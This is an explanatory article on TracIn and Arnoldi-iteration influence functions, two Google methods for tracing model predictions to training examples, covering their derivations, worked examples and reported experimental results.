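# TracIn and Arnoldi influence functions: two Google methods for tracing a model's predictions to its training data

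## The task: finding the training examples behind a prediction

Training data attribution estimates how much each example in a machine-learning model's training set contributed to a given output. Engineers use the estimates to clean data sets and to work out why a model fails on certain inputs. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) also lists copyright questions, where someone wants to trace an output to its source. An exact answer would require retraining the model many times, so most work in the field concerns approximations that need less computation. Two of these came from researchers at Google. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn. *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues, 2021) sped up an older technique,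 the influence function, with Arnoldi iteration, a procedure from numerical linear algebra.

In one example of the task, Garima and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on the 1.28 million labelled photographs in ImageNet, and the network classified a photograph of a microphone as a band-aid. They then ranked the training images by how much each had helped the network with this photograph. The top-ranked images showed a different style of microphone, and the researchers suggested that adding more pictures like the misclassified one might fix the error. They had not tested this fix, but attribution should supply leads like it.

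A network of this sort is a function with a large number of adjustable values, its parameters, written θ. An example z is an input together with its label. The loss L(z, θ) is a number that is high when the model does badly on z. The gradient ∇L(z, θ) is a list of slopes, one per parameter, and it points in the direction in which the loss on z rises fastest. Gradient descent trains the model by moving the parameters a short distance the other way, over and over:

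θ(new) = θ − η ∇L(z, θ)

Here η is the step size. In practice each step averages the gradients of a small batch of examples. Engineers usually save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, at intervals during training.

A step taken for one example also changes the loss on all the others. For a small step that lowers the loss on z, the effect on a second example z′ depends on the dot product of the two examples' gradients (the sum of their entry-by-entry products). The step lowers the loss on z′ if the dot product is positive and raises it if the dot product is negative. TracIn and influence functions both build on this fact.

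Both methods give each training example a score for a given test example, meaning the example whose prediction needs explaining. By the method's estimate, a training example with a positive score lowered the loss on the test example, and one with a negative score raised it. The first is called a proponent and the second an opponent. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, used "helpful" and "harmful" instead. Garima and colleagues preferred neutral words because the test example may have the wrong label, in which case a proponent pushed the model towards the mistake.

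An example's self-influence is its influence score on itself. A typical training image has low self-influence because the model could have learned the same thing from many similar images. A mislabelled image tends to have high self-influence because little else in the data supports its label. Koh and Liang tested this on 4,147 training emails after flipping the spam labels on a random tenth of them. They found the flipped labels faster by checking emails in order of self-influence than in order of training loss.

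### Removing an example and retraining

The plainest definition of influence is counterfactual. Train the model on all the data and record its loss on z′. Then remove z, train again, and compare:

LOO(z, z′) = L(z′, θ trained without z) − L(z′, θ trained with z)

This is leave-one-out influence, which is positive when the model does worse without z, so proponents again have positive influence. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, trace the idea to the statisticians Cook and Weisberg, who described "case deletion diagnostics" for much smaller models in 1982.

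With n training examples, computing all the scores takes n + 1 training runs. ImageNet would require about 1.28 million runs, which would take one machine about 146 years even at an hour per run. Two runs on identical data also end with somewhat different losses on z′, because they start from different random parameters and see the examples in a different order. The effect of deleting a single example can easily be too small to detect amid that variation. Averaging over repeated runs reduces the error, but Hammoudeh and Lowd explain that halving it takes about four times as many runs for every example.

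Feldman and Zhang reduced the computation needed for retraining by training many models on random subsets of the data. For each example, they compared the models trained with it to those trained without it, so every model provided information about every example. They still needed 2,000 models for ImageNet.

Leave-one-out influence is also a debatable target. Garima and colleagues point to training sets that contain copies or near copies. If an image appears twice, deleting either copy changes almost nothing, so both score close to zero even when the pair determined the prediction.

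### The influence function

Koh and Liang avoided retraining by adapting a tool from robust statistics. They considered what happens when the weight of z in the training loss changes slightly. If training minimises the average loss over n examples, changing the weight of z means adding a term ε L(z, θ) to that average. The loss is unchanged at ε = 0. At ε = −1/n, the added term cancels z's share of the average, which amounts to removing z.

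The derivation is short. At the minimum, the gradient of the average loss is zero. The extra term upsets this balance by ε∇L(z), and the parameters must shift by some amount Δ to restore it. For a small shift, the average gradient changes by HΔ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Each entry of H gives the rate at which the slope for one parameter changes as another parameter moves. Balance therefore requires

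HΔ + ε∇L(z) = 0, and so Δ = −ε H⁻¹∇L(z)

Setting ε = −1/n gives the estimated shift from removing z, and a dot product with the test example's gradient turns that shift into a change in test loss. The result approximates LOO(z, z′). The factor 1/n is the same for every training example and does not affect the ranking, so it can go:

I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

This is the influence function. Koh and Liang's version has a minus sign in front because they measured how the test loss changes when z gains weight. The formula above follows Schioppa and colleagues, who leave the minus sign out so that a positive score means a proponent, as in TracIn.

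The rightmost factor, the training gradient ∇L(z), describes how z pulls on the parameters. It is large for examples that the model fits badly, so outliers often get large scores. The test gradient ∇L(z′) describes which parameter changes matter for the prediction. The inverse Hessian between them accounts for the rest of the training set, which Koh and Liang describe as the "resistance" of the other training points. In directions where the training loss curves steeply, moving the parameters would quickly raise the loss on many other examples, so z cannot shift them far. It can shift them further in directions where the loss is nearly flat.

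The effect can be very large. Suppose the loss has curvature 10 in one direction and 0.01 in another, and both gradients have a component of 1 in each. The first direction then adds 1/10 = 0.1 to the score, and the second adds 1/0.01 = 100. Such directions are eigenvectors of the Hessian, and their curvatures are its eigenvalues.

Koh and Liang showed the effect of leaving out the inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, using a linear classifier that separates handwritten 1s from 7s. Many of the training 7s were harmful for a test 7. These 7s, for the model, were quite unlike the test image, and training on them lowered the model's confidence that it was a 7. Without H⁻¹, every training 7 counts as helpful and every 1 as harmful, because pixel values are never negative.

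They also tested a case in which they had planted the cause themselves. They removed 20 of the 24 children under ten from a training set of about 20,000 diabetic patients, then trained another linear classifier to predict which patients would return to hospital. Three of the four remaining children had been readmitted, and the model misjudged many children in the test set. The influence scores for one misjudged child revealed the cause. Each of the four training children was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient, with the three readmitted children as opponents and the fourth as a proponent. The model's coefficients did not reveal the cause, since 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the one marking a patient as a child.

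### Where neural networks break the assumptions

The derivation assumes that the model has converged to a minimum of the training loss, where the average gradient is zero. It also assumes that the loss is twice differentiable and, at least near the minimum, strictly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction. This guarantees that H has an inverse and that the parameters have a single nearby minimum to move to. Linear classifiers with a penalty on large parameters meet these conditions, and for one of them Koh and Liang found that predicted leave-one-out changes closely matched the actual ones.

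Ordinary neural networks meet neither condition. Engineers often stop training early to save computing time or prevent overfitting. Koh and Liang trained a tiny network for 500,000 steps, and it still had not converged. Its training loss fell from 0.14 to 0.12 over the next 500,000 steps. The loss is not convex either. A network with more parameters than training examples generally has many equally good minima, and which one training reaches depends on the starting point. The loss is completely flat in some directions, which gives H an eigenvalue of zero and means it has no inverse. The loss may curve downwards in other directions, which gives H negative eigenvalues. A negative eigenvalue reverses the sign of that direction's contribution, so agreement between the two gradients counts against the training example. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues write in their textbook *Trustworthy Machine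 Learning* (2023) that "in practice, we ignore the assumptions and hope our method still works."

The usual fix is damping, which adds a small constant λ to every diagonal entry of H. If λ is large enough, all the eigenvalues become positive and the inverse exists. Many later researchers also replace H with the Gauss-Newton matrix, a related matrix that has no negative eigenvalues for the usual loss functions. But damping is equivalent to adding a penalty for moving away from the trained parameters, so the score no longer estimates the effect of retraining without that penalty. Hammoudeh and Lowd add that λ is hard to choose, because there may be no correct answer to tune it against.

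How well influence scores match the effect of removing a training example depends on how the network is retrained. Koh and Liang reported a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes in loss for an unconverged network of 2,616 parameters, but they retrained it by continuing from the existing parameters for 30,000 steps. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) instead went back to the original starting point and trained again without the example. Across five networks for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between influence scores and the result was between −0.08 and 0.12, so there was hardly any relation. They deleted only 20 examples per network, which makes the individual figures rough, but none of the five networks showed a useful match. For a neural network, an influence score therefore seems better read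 as an estimate of what happens when a trained model adjusts slightly to the removal of an example than as a forecast of training from scratch.

### The cost of the inverse Hessian

Even where the formula gives good estimates, nobody can evaluate it directly for a large model. The Hessian of a model with p parameters has p² entries. That is 57.6 billion entries for a small network of 240,000 parameters. For a model of 300 million parameters, the largest size that Schioppa and colleagues tested, it is 9 × 10¹⁶ entries, or about 360 petabytes at four bytes each. Inverting the matrix also takes on the order of p³ operations.

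However, the formula needs only the product of H⁻¹ with a gradient, not H⁻¹ itself. The basic tool for computing this product is the Hessian-vector product Hv, the Hessian multiplied by a vector v. Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in direction v. One could approximate it by computing the gradient at θ and at a point a tiny distance along v, then dividing the difference by that distance. A method Barak Pearlmutter published in 1994 computes Hv exactly with about as much computation as a gradient, without storing anything larger than a few lists of p numbers.

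That yields H times a vector, while influence functions need H⁻¹ times a vector. Koh and Liang bridged the gap with LiSSA, an iterative procedure due to Agarwal, Bullins and Hazan. It starts from r₀ = v and repeats

rⱼ = v + (I − H) rⱼ₋₁

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector unchanged. If the sequence settles on some r, then r = v + r − Hr, hence Hr = v and r = H⁻¹v, as required. Each round takes one Hessian-vector product, which LiSSA estimates from a single random training example or a small batch. Users must first scale the loss down so that no eigenvalue of H is too large, or the sequence diverges.

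Flat directions make LiSSA slow. In a direction with eigenvalue 0.001, each round removes only a thousandth of the remaining error, so about 37% is left after 1,000 rounds and just under 1% after 5,000. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) says LiSSA usually needs thousands of rounds. Stopping early does the most damage in the flat directions, where the inverse Hessian has its greatest weight, and Wang and colleagues found those directions essential for good scores. LiSSA also relies on random sampling, to which *Faithful and Fast Influence Function via Advanced Sampling* (2025) attributes its inaccurate estimates.

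LiSSA computes H⁻¹v for one vector v, not H⁻¹ itself, so the result can't be reused for a different vector. To reduce the number of runs, Koh and Liang ran LiSSA on the test gradient, then took the dot product of the result with each training gradient. This requires only one run per test example, however large the training set, but Hammoudeh and Lowd cite cases in which a single run took several hours. The ordering doesn't help with self-influence, where each training example is its own test example, so scoring all of ImageNet would take 1.28 million runs.

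TracIn adds up gradient dot products over checkpoints saved during training, without using the Hessian. Arnoldi influence keeps a small part of the Hessian, the directions with the largest eigenvalues in absolute value, which it can compute once and reuse for every example.

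## Computing TracIn scores from saved checkpoints

Suppose an engineer already knows the test example z′ when training starts, and each training step uses a single example. The engineer could measure the loss on z′ after every step and credit the change to the example that the step used. Garima and colleagues define the ideal TracIn score this way, as the sum of the drops in loss over all the steps t that used z:

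TracInIdeal(z, z′) = Σ [L(z′, θₜ) − L(z′, θₜ₊₁)]

Here θₜ stands for the parameters just before step t. Each step uses exactly one training example, so the sum of all the examples' scores includes every step. The intermediate losses cancel, leaving L(z′, θ₀) − L(z′, θ_T), the total drop in loss on z′ over training. Garima and colleagues state this as a lemma. Influence functions lack this property because the training gradients sum to zero at a minimum of the training loss, so the influence scores for any test example also sum to zero.

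### From single steps to checkpoints

In practice engineers choose the test example after training, so nobody has measured its loss at every step. A first-order approximation replaces the measurement. For a small step, the loss on z′ changes by roughly the dot product of its gradient with the change in the parameters. Gradient descent changes the parameters by −ηₜ∇L(z, θₜ), so the drop in loss is about ηₜ∇L(z, θₜ) · ∇L(z′, θₜ), with an error that shrinks with the square of the step size. Summing over the steps that used z gives TracIn:

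TracIn(z, z′) = Σ ηₜ ∇L(z, θₜ) · ∇L(z′, θₜ)

The approximation also lets TracIn separate the effects of examples in a minibatch. A step on b examples follows the average of their gradients, so the estimated drop in loss is a sum with one term per example, which is that example's dot product multiplied by ηₜ/b. There is no obvious way to divide the measured drop among the examples, and an even split would give harmful examples the same credit as helpful ones.

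To check the approximation, Garima and colleagues trained a network with 240,000 parameters on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For 100 test images, they compared the estimated change in loss at each training step with the actual change. The correlation was 0.978, so the approximation loses little accuracy.

The next one costs more. TracIn still needs the parameters at every step, and engineers keep only a few checkpoints. TracInCP, the practical version, sums over those:

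TracInCP(z, z′) = Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇L(z, θᵢ) · ∇L(z′, θᵢ)

Now θᵢ is the i-th checkpoint and ηᵢ is the step size in the stretch of training before it. The derivation assumes that, between checkpoints, training uses each example exactly once and keeps the step size constant. It then replaces the parameters at the time an example is used with the next checkpoint. Saving one checkpoint per epoch (a full pass through the data) satisfies the first assumption. Garima and colleagues often used only every 30th checkpoint, which violates it. They still consider the formula useful, because the assumption is needed only for the scores to add up to roughly the total drop in loss.

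TracInCP can also be interpreted as an estimate of the effect of one extra training step on z at each checkpoint. Under this interpretation, z does not have to be in the training set, so engineers can score data they have not yet trained on.

Take a model with two parameters, two checkpoints and a step size of 0.1:

| Checkpoint | Training gradient | Test gradient | Dot product | Times step size |
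|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | (2, 0) | 6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | (0.5, −1) | (0.2, 0.5) | −0.4 | −0.04 |

The score is 0.6 − 0.04 = 0.56, so the training example is a proponent. Using only the last checkpoint would give −0.04, which would make the example an opponent.

### Which checkpoints to use

Garima and colleagues recommend using checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling steadily, with more of them where it falls faster. The loss fluctuates too much at the very start of training, and after convergence the gradients are tiny and add little. The researchers also warn that scores from the final model alone could be noisy. On MNIST, scores from a single checkpoint in the middle of training matched the step-by-step TracIn scores better than scores from the last checkpoint did.

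Different checkpoints contain different information. In a search for mislabelled images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, TracIn found more deer and frogs with the 30th checkpoint and more trucks with the 150th. "Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent" suggests that the network learned the classes at different times. The step sizes mattered less, since giving all checkpoints equal weight produced similar results.

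Later researchers have often ignored this advice. Isonuma and Titov (2024), in *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models*, note that people often use only the last checkpoint to save computation, a variant known as GradDot. This variant is sometimes still called TracIn, as in the baseline used in *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025). A poor result for "TracIn" may therefore come from the version that its inventors advised against.

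### Which layers to use, and how to shrink the gradients

Storing a full gradient for every training example soon becomes impractical. For their larger models, Garima and colleagues used only the last layer. In a fully connected layer, which multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights, the gradient for the weights has a simple structure. Each entry is the product of one entry of x and one entry of g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. Mathematicians call such a matrix rank 1. The dot product of two of these gradients therefore factors:

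gradient dot product = (g · g′)(x · x′)

For a layer with 2,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this takes about 3,000 multiplications instead of 2 million. It also makes the score easier to interpret. In the last layer of a classifier, x holds the features the network extracted from the example, and g is usually the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer. Two examples get a large score if the network represents them similarly and makes similar errors on them.

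Random projection works for any layer and compresses each gradient by multiplying it by a random matrix with d rows, where d is far smaller than the number of parameters. If the matrix entries are independent with mean zero and variance 1/d, the dot product of two compressed gradients equals the original dot product on average, and a larger d reduces the noise. Engineers can compress the training gradients once and reuse them for every test example. They can also join the compressed gradients from all the checkpoints into one long vector per example, so that a standard nearest-neighbour search finds the top proponents quickly.

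Using only the last layer has a drawback that two of TracIn's inventors later helped to document. *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (Yeh, Taly and colleagues, 2022) describes a "cancellation effect", in which training examples have large gradients that pull a parameter in opposite directions. The parameter hardly moves, but TracIn still counts every gradient. The paper reports an extreme case in a small network that sorted news articles by topic. The network's 102 bias parameters (constants added to a layer's output) received more total gradient than its roughly 21,000 weights, but over training the biases moved 0.74 and the weights 4.37.

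Yeh and colleagues then removed the top proponents of test articles, retrained the network and measured its output for the correct topic. The output should fall, and it did, by an average of 0.077 when they ranked the examples by first-layer gradients, 0.065 with all layers and 0.016 with the last layer. Removing opponents should raise the output. It rose by 0.045 with the first layer and 0.046 with all layers, but fell by 0.032 with the last layer.

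They therefore proposed TracIn-WE, which uses only the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word at a language model's input. Only words that both examples share contribute to the score, so it takes little compute. On a data set of toxic comments, removing its top proponents lowered the output for the correct label by 0.100, against 0.013 for last-layer TracIn. Because every text has the same start and end markers, the method can also link sentences that share no words. Its advantage was smaller (0.018 against 0.006) in a test that allowed only training sentences with little overlap and kept the embeddings fixed during training. Yeh and colleagues studied last-layer cancellation only in classifiers that they had trained as a whole, and they say the result may not hold for models that generate text or when only the last layer is trained.

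### Large gradients

A dot product can be large because two gradients point the same way or because one of them is long. In a two-class classifier, the entries of g are ±0.01 when the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 and ±0.99 when it gives it 0.01, so the second gradient is 99 times as long for the same features. Training examples that the model gets badly wrong can therefore dominate the rankings for many unrelated test examples. Garima and colleagues ran into this problem and removed misclassified training examples from the rankings they displayed for text and ImageNet.

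The more general remedy is to normalise the gradients. Hammoudeh and Lowd divide each gradient by its length, which replaces the dot product with the cosine of the angle between the gradients. They found that this version of TracInCP ranked examples particularly well. But normalising also removes information, because an example with a large gradient does move the model further. In the worked example above, the cosines are 0.95 and −0.66, so the second checkpoint, where the gradients were small, now counts almost as much as the first, and the score falls from 0.56 to 0.028. Normalised scores also no longer add up to an estimate of the drop in loss.

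For text, length creates a further bias. *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) used a TracIn-style score to choose training data for language models. It averaged the loss over the tokens (words or parts of words) in each answer, and found that longer answers had smaller gradients. Selecting data for a set of reasoning tasks by dot product gave examples averaging 19 tokens, against 105 for a random selection. The model trained on them scored 37.4, below the 38.9 from random data. Selecting by cosine similarity raised the average length to 101 tokens and the score to 41.5. *OptiSelect* (2026) describes work in which uncorrected scores instead favoured long examples, which could happen if the loss is summed over tokens rather than averaged.

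### Models trained with Adam

The formula assumes plain gradient descent, but engineers usually train language models with Adam. Adam keeps running averages of each parameter's gradients and squared gradients, and moves the parameter in proportion to the first average divided by the square root of the second. A parameter whose gradients are always small can therefore move as far as one whose gradients are large. Garima and colleagues acknowledged that the step-by-step derivation would have to change for other optimizers, but they expected TracInCP to keep its form and applied it to a house-price model they had trained with Adam.

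Xia and colleagues changed the formula. They replaced the training gradient with Γ(z, θ), the update that Adam would make for example z, and used the cosine for the reason given above:

Inf(z, z′) = Σᵢ ηᵢ cos(∇L(z′, θᵢ), Γ(z, θᵢ))

Γ depends on Adam's running averages, which come from a short preliminary training run, normally on 5% of the data. In one comparison, this run used all the data, and models were then trained on 5% of it, selected with each formula. The average score over three benchmarks was 46.0 with random data, 49.7 with the plain gradient formula and 50.5 with the Adam formula, so the plain gradient formula was enough to get most of the gain over random data.

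Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a much larger difference in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, using a related method that also estimates contributions during training. Under Adam, scores based on plain gradient descent had a correlation of only about 0.11 with the true contributions, while their corrected scores had a correlation above 0.99. The two findings may be compatible, since choosing a useful 5% of a data set requires less precision than scoring each example correctly.

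The correction makes TracIn less convenient. As *dattri-LLM* (2026) explains, an exact version needs Adam's running averages from the step when the model trained on the example, and a checkpoint that stores only parameters does not contain them. Random projection also has to come after Adam's rescaling, which applies to each parameter separately, because projection mixes the parameters together.

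### The search for corrupted labels

Garima and colleagues tested TracIn mainly by using self-influence to find wrong labels. They trained a network on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. For 10% of the images, they then replaced the correct label with the wrong label that this network considered most likely, and trained again. Ranking the images by TracInCP self-influence put more than 80% of the corrupted labels in the first 20% of the list, compared with 20% for a random order. Rankings by influence functions and by representer points, a third method that works on the last layer, each put less than 50% there.

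All three methods used only the last layer in this test, which makes the comparison fair but does not show how influence functions perform on a whole network. On MNIST, the researchers applied both TracIn and influence functions to all the parameters, and TracIn again did better. However, they had to estimate the inverse Hessian with a randomised procedure that gave noisy scores, so the result does not show whether influence functions did worse because of the formula or because of the estimate. Step-by-step TracIn found the corrupted labels slightly faster than TracInCP.

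Finding wrong labels by self-influence also does not test whether TracIn can pick out the training examples behind a prediction on a different image. The dot product of a gradient with itself is its squared length, so TracInCP self-influence is a weighted sum of squared gradient lengths. The result therefore shows only that corrupted examples have large gradients during training. The test would not work with the normalised version, because every gradient has a cosine of 1 with itself and all examples would get the same score.

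For ImageNet, Garima and colleagues used three checkpoints and compressed each last-layer gradient to 1,472 numbers. They meant this to show that the method scales, and they state that it was not an evaluation. The proponents were mostly images with the same label as the test image. The opponents of a chameleon image included a related lizard, broccoli and jackfruit. Liu and Pruthi (2021), in *TracIn*, describe a less obvious proponent for a photograph of a zucchini in a seatbelt. It was a picture labeled "sunglasses" that also contained a seatbelt, and it helped because it taught the model that a seatbelt does not determine the label. These explanations are plausible, but nobody removed the images and retrained the model to check them.

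### Duplicates and the question TracIn answers

Garima and colleagues defend TracIn's definition of influence by objecting to how leave-one-out treats duplicate examples. Suppose the loss on a test image drops from 2.0 to 0.5 if the training set contains a certain picture, whether once or twice, and stays at 2.0 without it. With two copies, leave-one-out gives each a score of zero. If no other example affects this loss, the ideal TracIn scores add up to 1.5. The copy visited first in training might get 1.2 and the other 0.3, and Hammoudeh and Lowd report that scores for identical examples can differ by orders of magnitude. TracInCP gives both copies equal scores regardless of their order, because it evaluates them at the same checkpoints.

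The argument is valid against deleting one example at a time, but retraining can still serve as a standard, because deleting both copies would reveal the full 1.5. A TracIn score still does not predict the effect of deleting an example, since deleting either copy alone would change nothing. The problem gets worse when engineers score data they have not yet trained on, because each of two near-duplicates gets full credit, although adding both helps about as much as adding one. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) describes this double counting for influence scores in general, and Xia and colleagues acknowledge that their own method has the same weakness.

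Leave-one-out therefore compares models trained on two different training sets, whereas TracIn divides up the change in loss over a single run, crediting each example with the immediate effect of the steps that used it. If a step on z lowers the loss and a later step on another example raises it again, the later step reduces the other example's score and leaves z's unchanged.

TracIn counts the parameter shift from each step on z in full, even if later steps shrink it. Predicting what would happen without z requires tracking that shift through the rest of training. If a step on z shifts the parameters by δ, the gradient at the next step changes by about Hδ, which leaves a shift of (I − ηH)δ after that step. Each later step multiplies the shift by another factor of this form. With a step size of 0.05, a shift in a direction of curvature 10 halves at every step, so less than 0.1% of it is left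 after ten steps. In a direction of curvature 0.01, 99.5% is left after the same ten steps.

*Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) identifies these factors as a first-order term missing from TracIn's analysis. Smaller steps do not remove the error, because training then needs more of them. The inverse Hessian in an influence function accounts for the same fading. If every step near a minimum repeated the same push, the remaining effects would add up to 0.05 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …) = 0.1 in the steep direction and 100 in the flat one. These totals are the inverses of the two curvatures, 10 and 0.01.

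Some methods do track each example's effect step by step through the whole run. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe one, HyDRA, which does this to estimate leave-one-out influence. The Hessian calculations slow it down by a factor of about 1,000, so it also has a fast version that treats the Hessians as zero. Without a penalty on large parameters, the fast version's formula is almost the same as TracIn's, except that it uses the test gradient from the end of training for every step.

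## Computing influence functions with Arnoldi iteration

Schioppa and colleagues avoid running LiSSA for every new gradient by working with the Hessian's eigenvectors. If g₁, g₂, … are the eigenvectors, each of length 1, and λ₁, λ₂, … are their eigenvalues, the influence function becomes a sum with one term per direction:

I(z, z′) = Σₖ (gₖ · ∇L(z)) (gₖ · ∇L(z′)) / λₖ

A model with p parameters has p of these terms. Most of the experiments kept only the 10 to 100 terms with the largest eigenvalues in absolute value.

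### The procedure

1. Draw a random vector with one entry per parameter and scale it to length 1.
2. Multiply the newest vector by the Hessian, using a Hessian-vector product on a batch of 512 training examples.
3. Subtract the result's components along all the earlier vectors, which leaves it at right angles to them, and scale it to length 1. Record the dot products and the length before scaling in a small matrix A.
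4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are about 200 vectors.
5. Find the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of A with a standard routine, and keep those with the largest eigenvalues in absolute value. The entries of each eigenvector give the proportions in which to mix the 200 vectors, and the mixture is one of the directions gₖ.
6. For each example to be scored, compute the dot product of its gradient with every gₖ.
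7. To score a pair of examples, multiply their dot products for each direction, divide by the eigenvalue and add up the results.

Repeatedly multiplying a vector by the Hessian turns it toward the steep directions. Suppose the Hessian has eigenvalues 10 and 0.1 and the starting vector is (1, 1). One multiplication gives (10, 0.1) and another gives (100, 0.01), which points almost exactly along the steep direction. Without step 3, all the later vectors would point that way too. Step 3 removes each new vector's components along the earlier ones, so it points in a new direction. The matrix A describes how the Hessian acts on the space these vectors span, and its largest eigenvalues approximate the Hessian's. A random subspace of the same size works less well because multiplying by the Hessian usually takes a vector out of it. Schioppa and colleagues needed many more random directions to recover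 the same eigenvalues.

Step 6 uses forward-mode differentiation, which computes how the loss changes along a chosen direction while the model processes the example. This gives the dot product directly, without storing the full gradient, so batches can be larger.

Steps 1 to 5 run once per model. Engineers then keep the eigenvalues and the directions, and use them to reduce each example to a list of 10 to 100 numbers. In *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023) divide each number by the square root of its eigenvalue, so that the dot product of two lists is the influence score. They cluster the lists of test examples to find groups of errors that come from the same training data.

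The Hessian is symmetric, and for symmetric matrices Arnoldi iteration simplifies to Lanczos iteration, where in exact arithmetic step 3 needs only the two most recent vectors. Schioppa and colleagues' algorithm subtracts the components along all the earlier vectors. This takes more computation, but it keeps the vectors at right angles despite rounding errors and the slightly different Hessian that each batch produces.

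### What truncation discards

For example, a model might have two parameters and a Hessian with 10 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The test gradient is (1, 1). Training example A has the gradient (2, 0), which lies only in the high-curvature direction, and B has the gradient (0, 0.5), which lies only in the low-curvature one.

| Score | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact influence function | 0.2 | 5 |
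| Largest eigenvalue only | 0.2 | 0 |
| Plain dot product | 2 | 0.5 |

B is 25 times as influential as A by the exact formula. Keeping only the largest eigenvalue reduces B's score to zero, because truncation discards the directions that the inverse Hessian weights most. The plain dot product also ranks A first, but it gives B a nonzero score.

Schioppa and colleagues defend truncation partly because a Hessian estimated from batches is always slightly wrong. They show that if the errors favour no particular direction, the variance they cause in H⁻¹v along an eigenvector is proportional to 1/λ². In the example, this makes the variance 10,000 times as large in the flat direction as in the steep one. If each eigenvalue could be off by 0.05, A's score would stay between 0.199 and 0.201, while B's could be anywhere from 3.3 to 10.

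That is a good reason to distrust the exact size of B's score, but a score of 0 is as far from the true value as the worst of these estimates, and it also reverses the ranking. The argument is stronger when the error exceeds the eigenvalue, because even the sign of the contribution is then uncertain.

The researchers also put a bound on the error from truncation, but it applies to a different quantity. The parameter shift Δ from removing z minimises the quadratic objective

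Q(Δ) = ½ ΔᵀHΔ − (1/n) ∇L(z) · Δ

An error of size e in Δ along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ raises Q by λe²/2, which is small if λ is small. The same error changes the influence score by e times the test gradient's component in that direction, whatever the eigenvalue. Without the factor 1/n, truncation gives B's shift an error of 5, which raises Q by only 1.25. An error of 5 in the steep direction would raise Q by 125, but the score would change by 5 in either case. The bound also requires every eigenvalue to be zero or positive, because Q has no minimum if one is negative. The largest model in the experiments had negative eigenvalues, and Schioppa and colleagues left those directions out.

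### Whether training moves along flat directions

Another argument for dropping the flat directions is that gradient updates tend to line up with the most sharply curved ones, so the flat ones might matter little. *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (2018) reports that, soon after training starts, the gradient lies mostly in the subspace spanned by the Hessian's top few eigenvectors, about as many as the data has classes. It suggests that learning may happen in that subspace.

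Song, Ahn and Yun (2024), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, tested this on small networks for digits, photographs and movie-review sentences. They trained each network normally until the gradient lay almost entirely in the top directions. The loss stopped falling when they kept only the part of each update in those directions, but it fell as fast as in ordinary training when they kept only the small remainder. The photograph network was only about 53% accurate on its training data at the switch, so the effect is not limited to the end of training.

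They attribute the misleading alignment to minibatch noise. In their example, the loss is ½(1000x² + y²), and the parameters have reached x = 0.01 and y = 0.5. The gradient is (10, 0.5), so it points almost entirely along the steep direction x, although y accounts for 71% of the remaining loss. Minibatch noise keeps moving x slightly away from its minimum, and because the slope is steep, each small displacement produces a large gradient. The updates in x mostly cancel out, while those in y add up.

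*Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) reproduces the main result, though training in the flat directions alone often became unstable with large steps. *BSFA* (2025) also found that updates in the flat directions drive progress, while those in the steep directions mainly affect stability. None of these experiments measured influence scores, but they undermine the idea that a network learns little along the directions that Arnoldi influence discards.

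A short training run does limit how much influence can build up in a flat direction. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, derive the effect of an example over t steps, assuming that its gradient and the Hessian stay roughly constant. The factor 1/λ in the influence function becomes

(1 − (1 − ηλ)ᵗ) / λ

With a step size of 0.1, A's effect in the example is 0.2 from the first step onwards. B's effect after t steps is 5(1 − 0.99ᵗ), which is 0.05 after one step, 0.197 after four, 0.245 after five and 3.17 after 100. B's effect is therefore larger than A's from the fifth step onwards, so truncation ranks the two correctly only if the model trains for four steps or fewer.

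In a completely flat direction, the factor is ηt, which gives the TracIn score. Bae, Lin and colleagues also show that stopping early acts much like damping with λ = 1/(ηt). Both shrink the contributions of flat directions without removing them, so a short training run is a better reason to damp than to truncate.

### Results on digits, translations and photographs

Schioppa and colleagues mostly tested whether self-influence could find mislabeled examples. They measured this with average precision, which is 100 if all the mislabeled examples rank first and close to the percentage of mislabeled examples if the order is random. Their main baseline was random projection at the final checkpoint, without any Hessian, so comparing against it shows what the eigenvectors and eigenvalues add.

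For one test they trained a network with 800,000 parameters on a tenth of MNIST, after randomly relabelling 20% of the images.

| Method | Average precision | Scoring time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Arnoldi, 10 directions | 84.0 | 0.2 |
| Arnoldi, 100 directions | 92.9 | 1.9 |
| Random projection, 100 directions | 93.9 | 1.9 |
| TracIn, last checkpoint | 94.0 | 5 |
| TracIn, 10 checkpoints | 98.7 | 42 |
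| LiSSA, 10 rounds | 95.0 | 4,900 |

Arnoldi influence scored slightly below random projection, so the Hessian did not help here. The researchers suspected that batches of 512 were too small and recomputed the Hessian-vector products on the full data set, but the results hardly changed. TracIn with ten checkpoints was clearly the best. It was also the best after they trained the network ten times as long, scoring 72.1 against 42.3 for Arnoldi influence with 100 directions.

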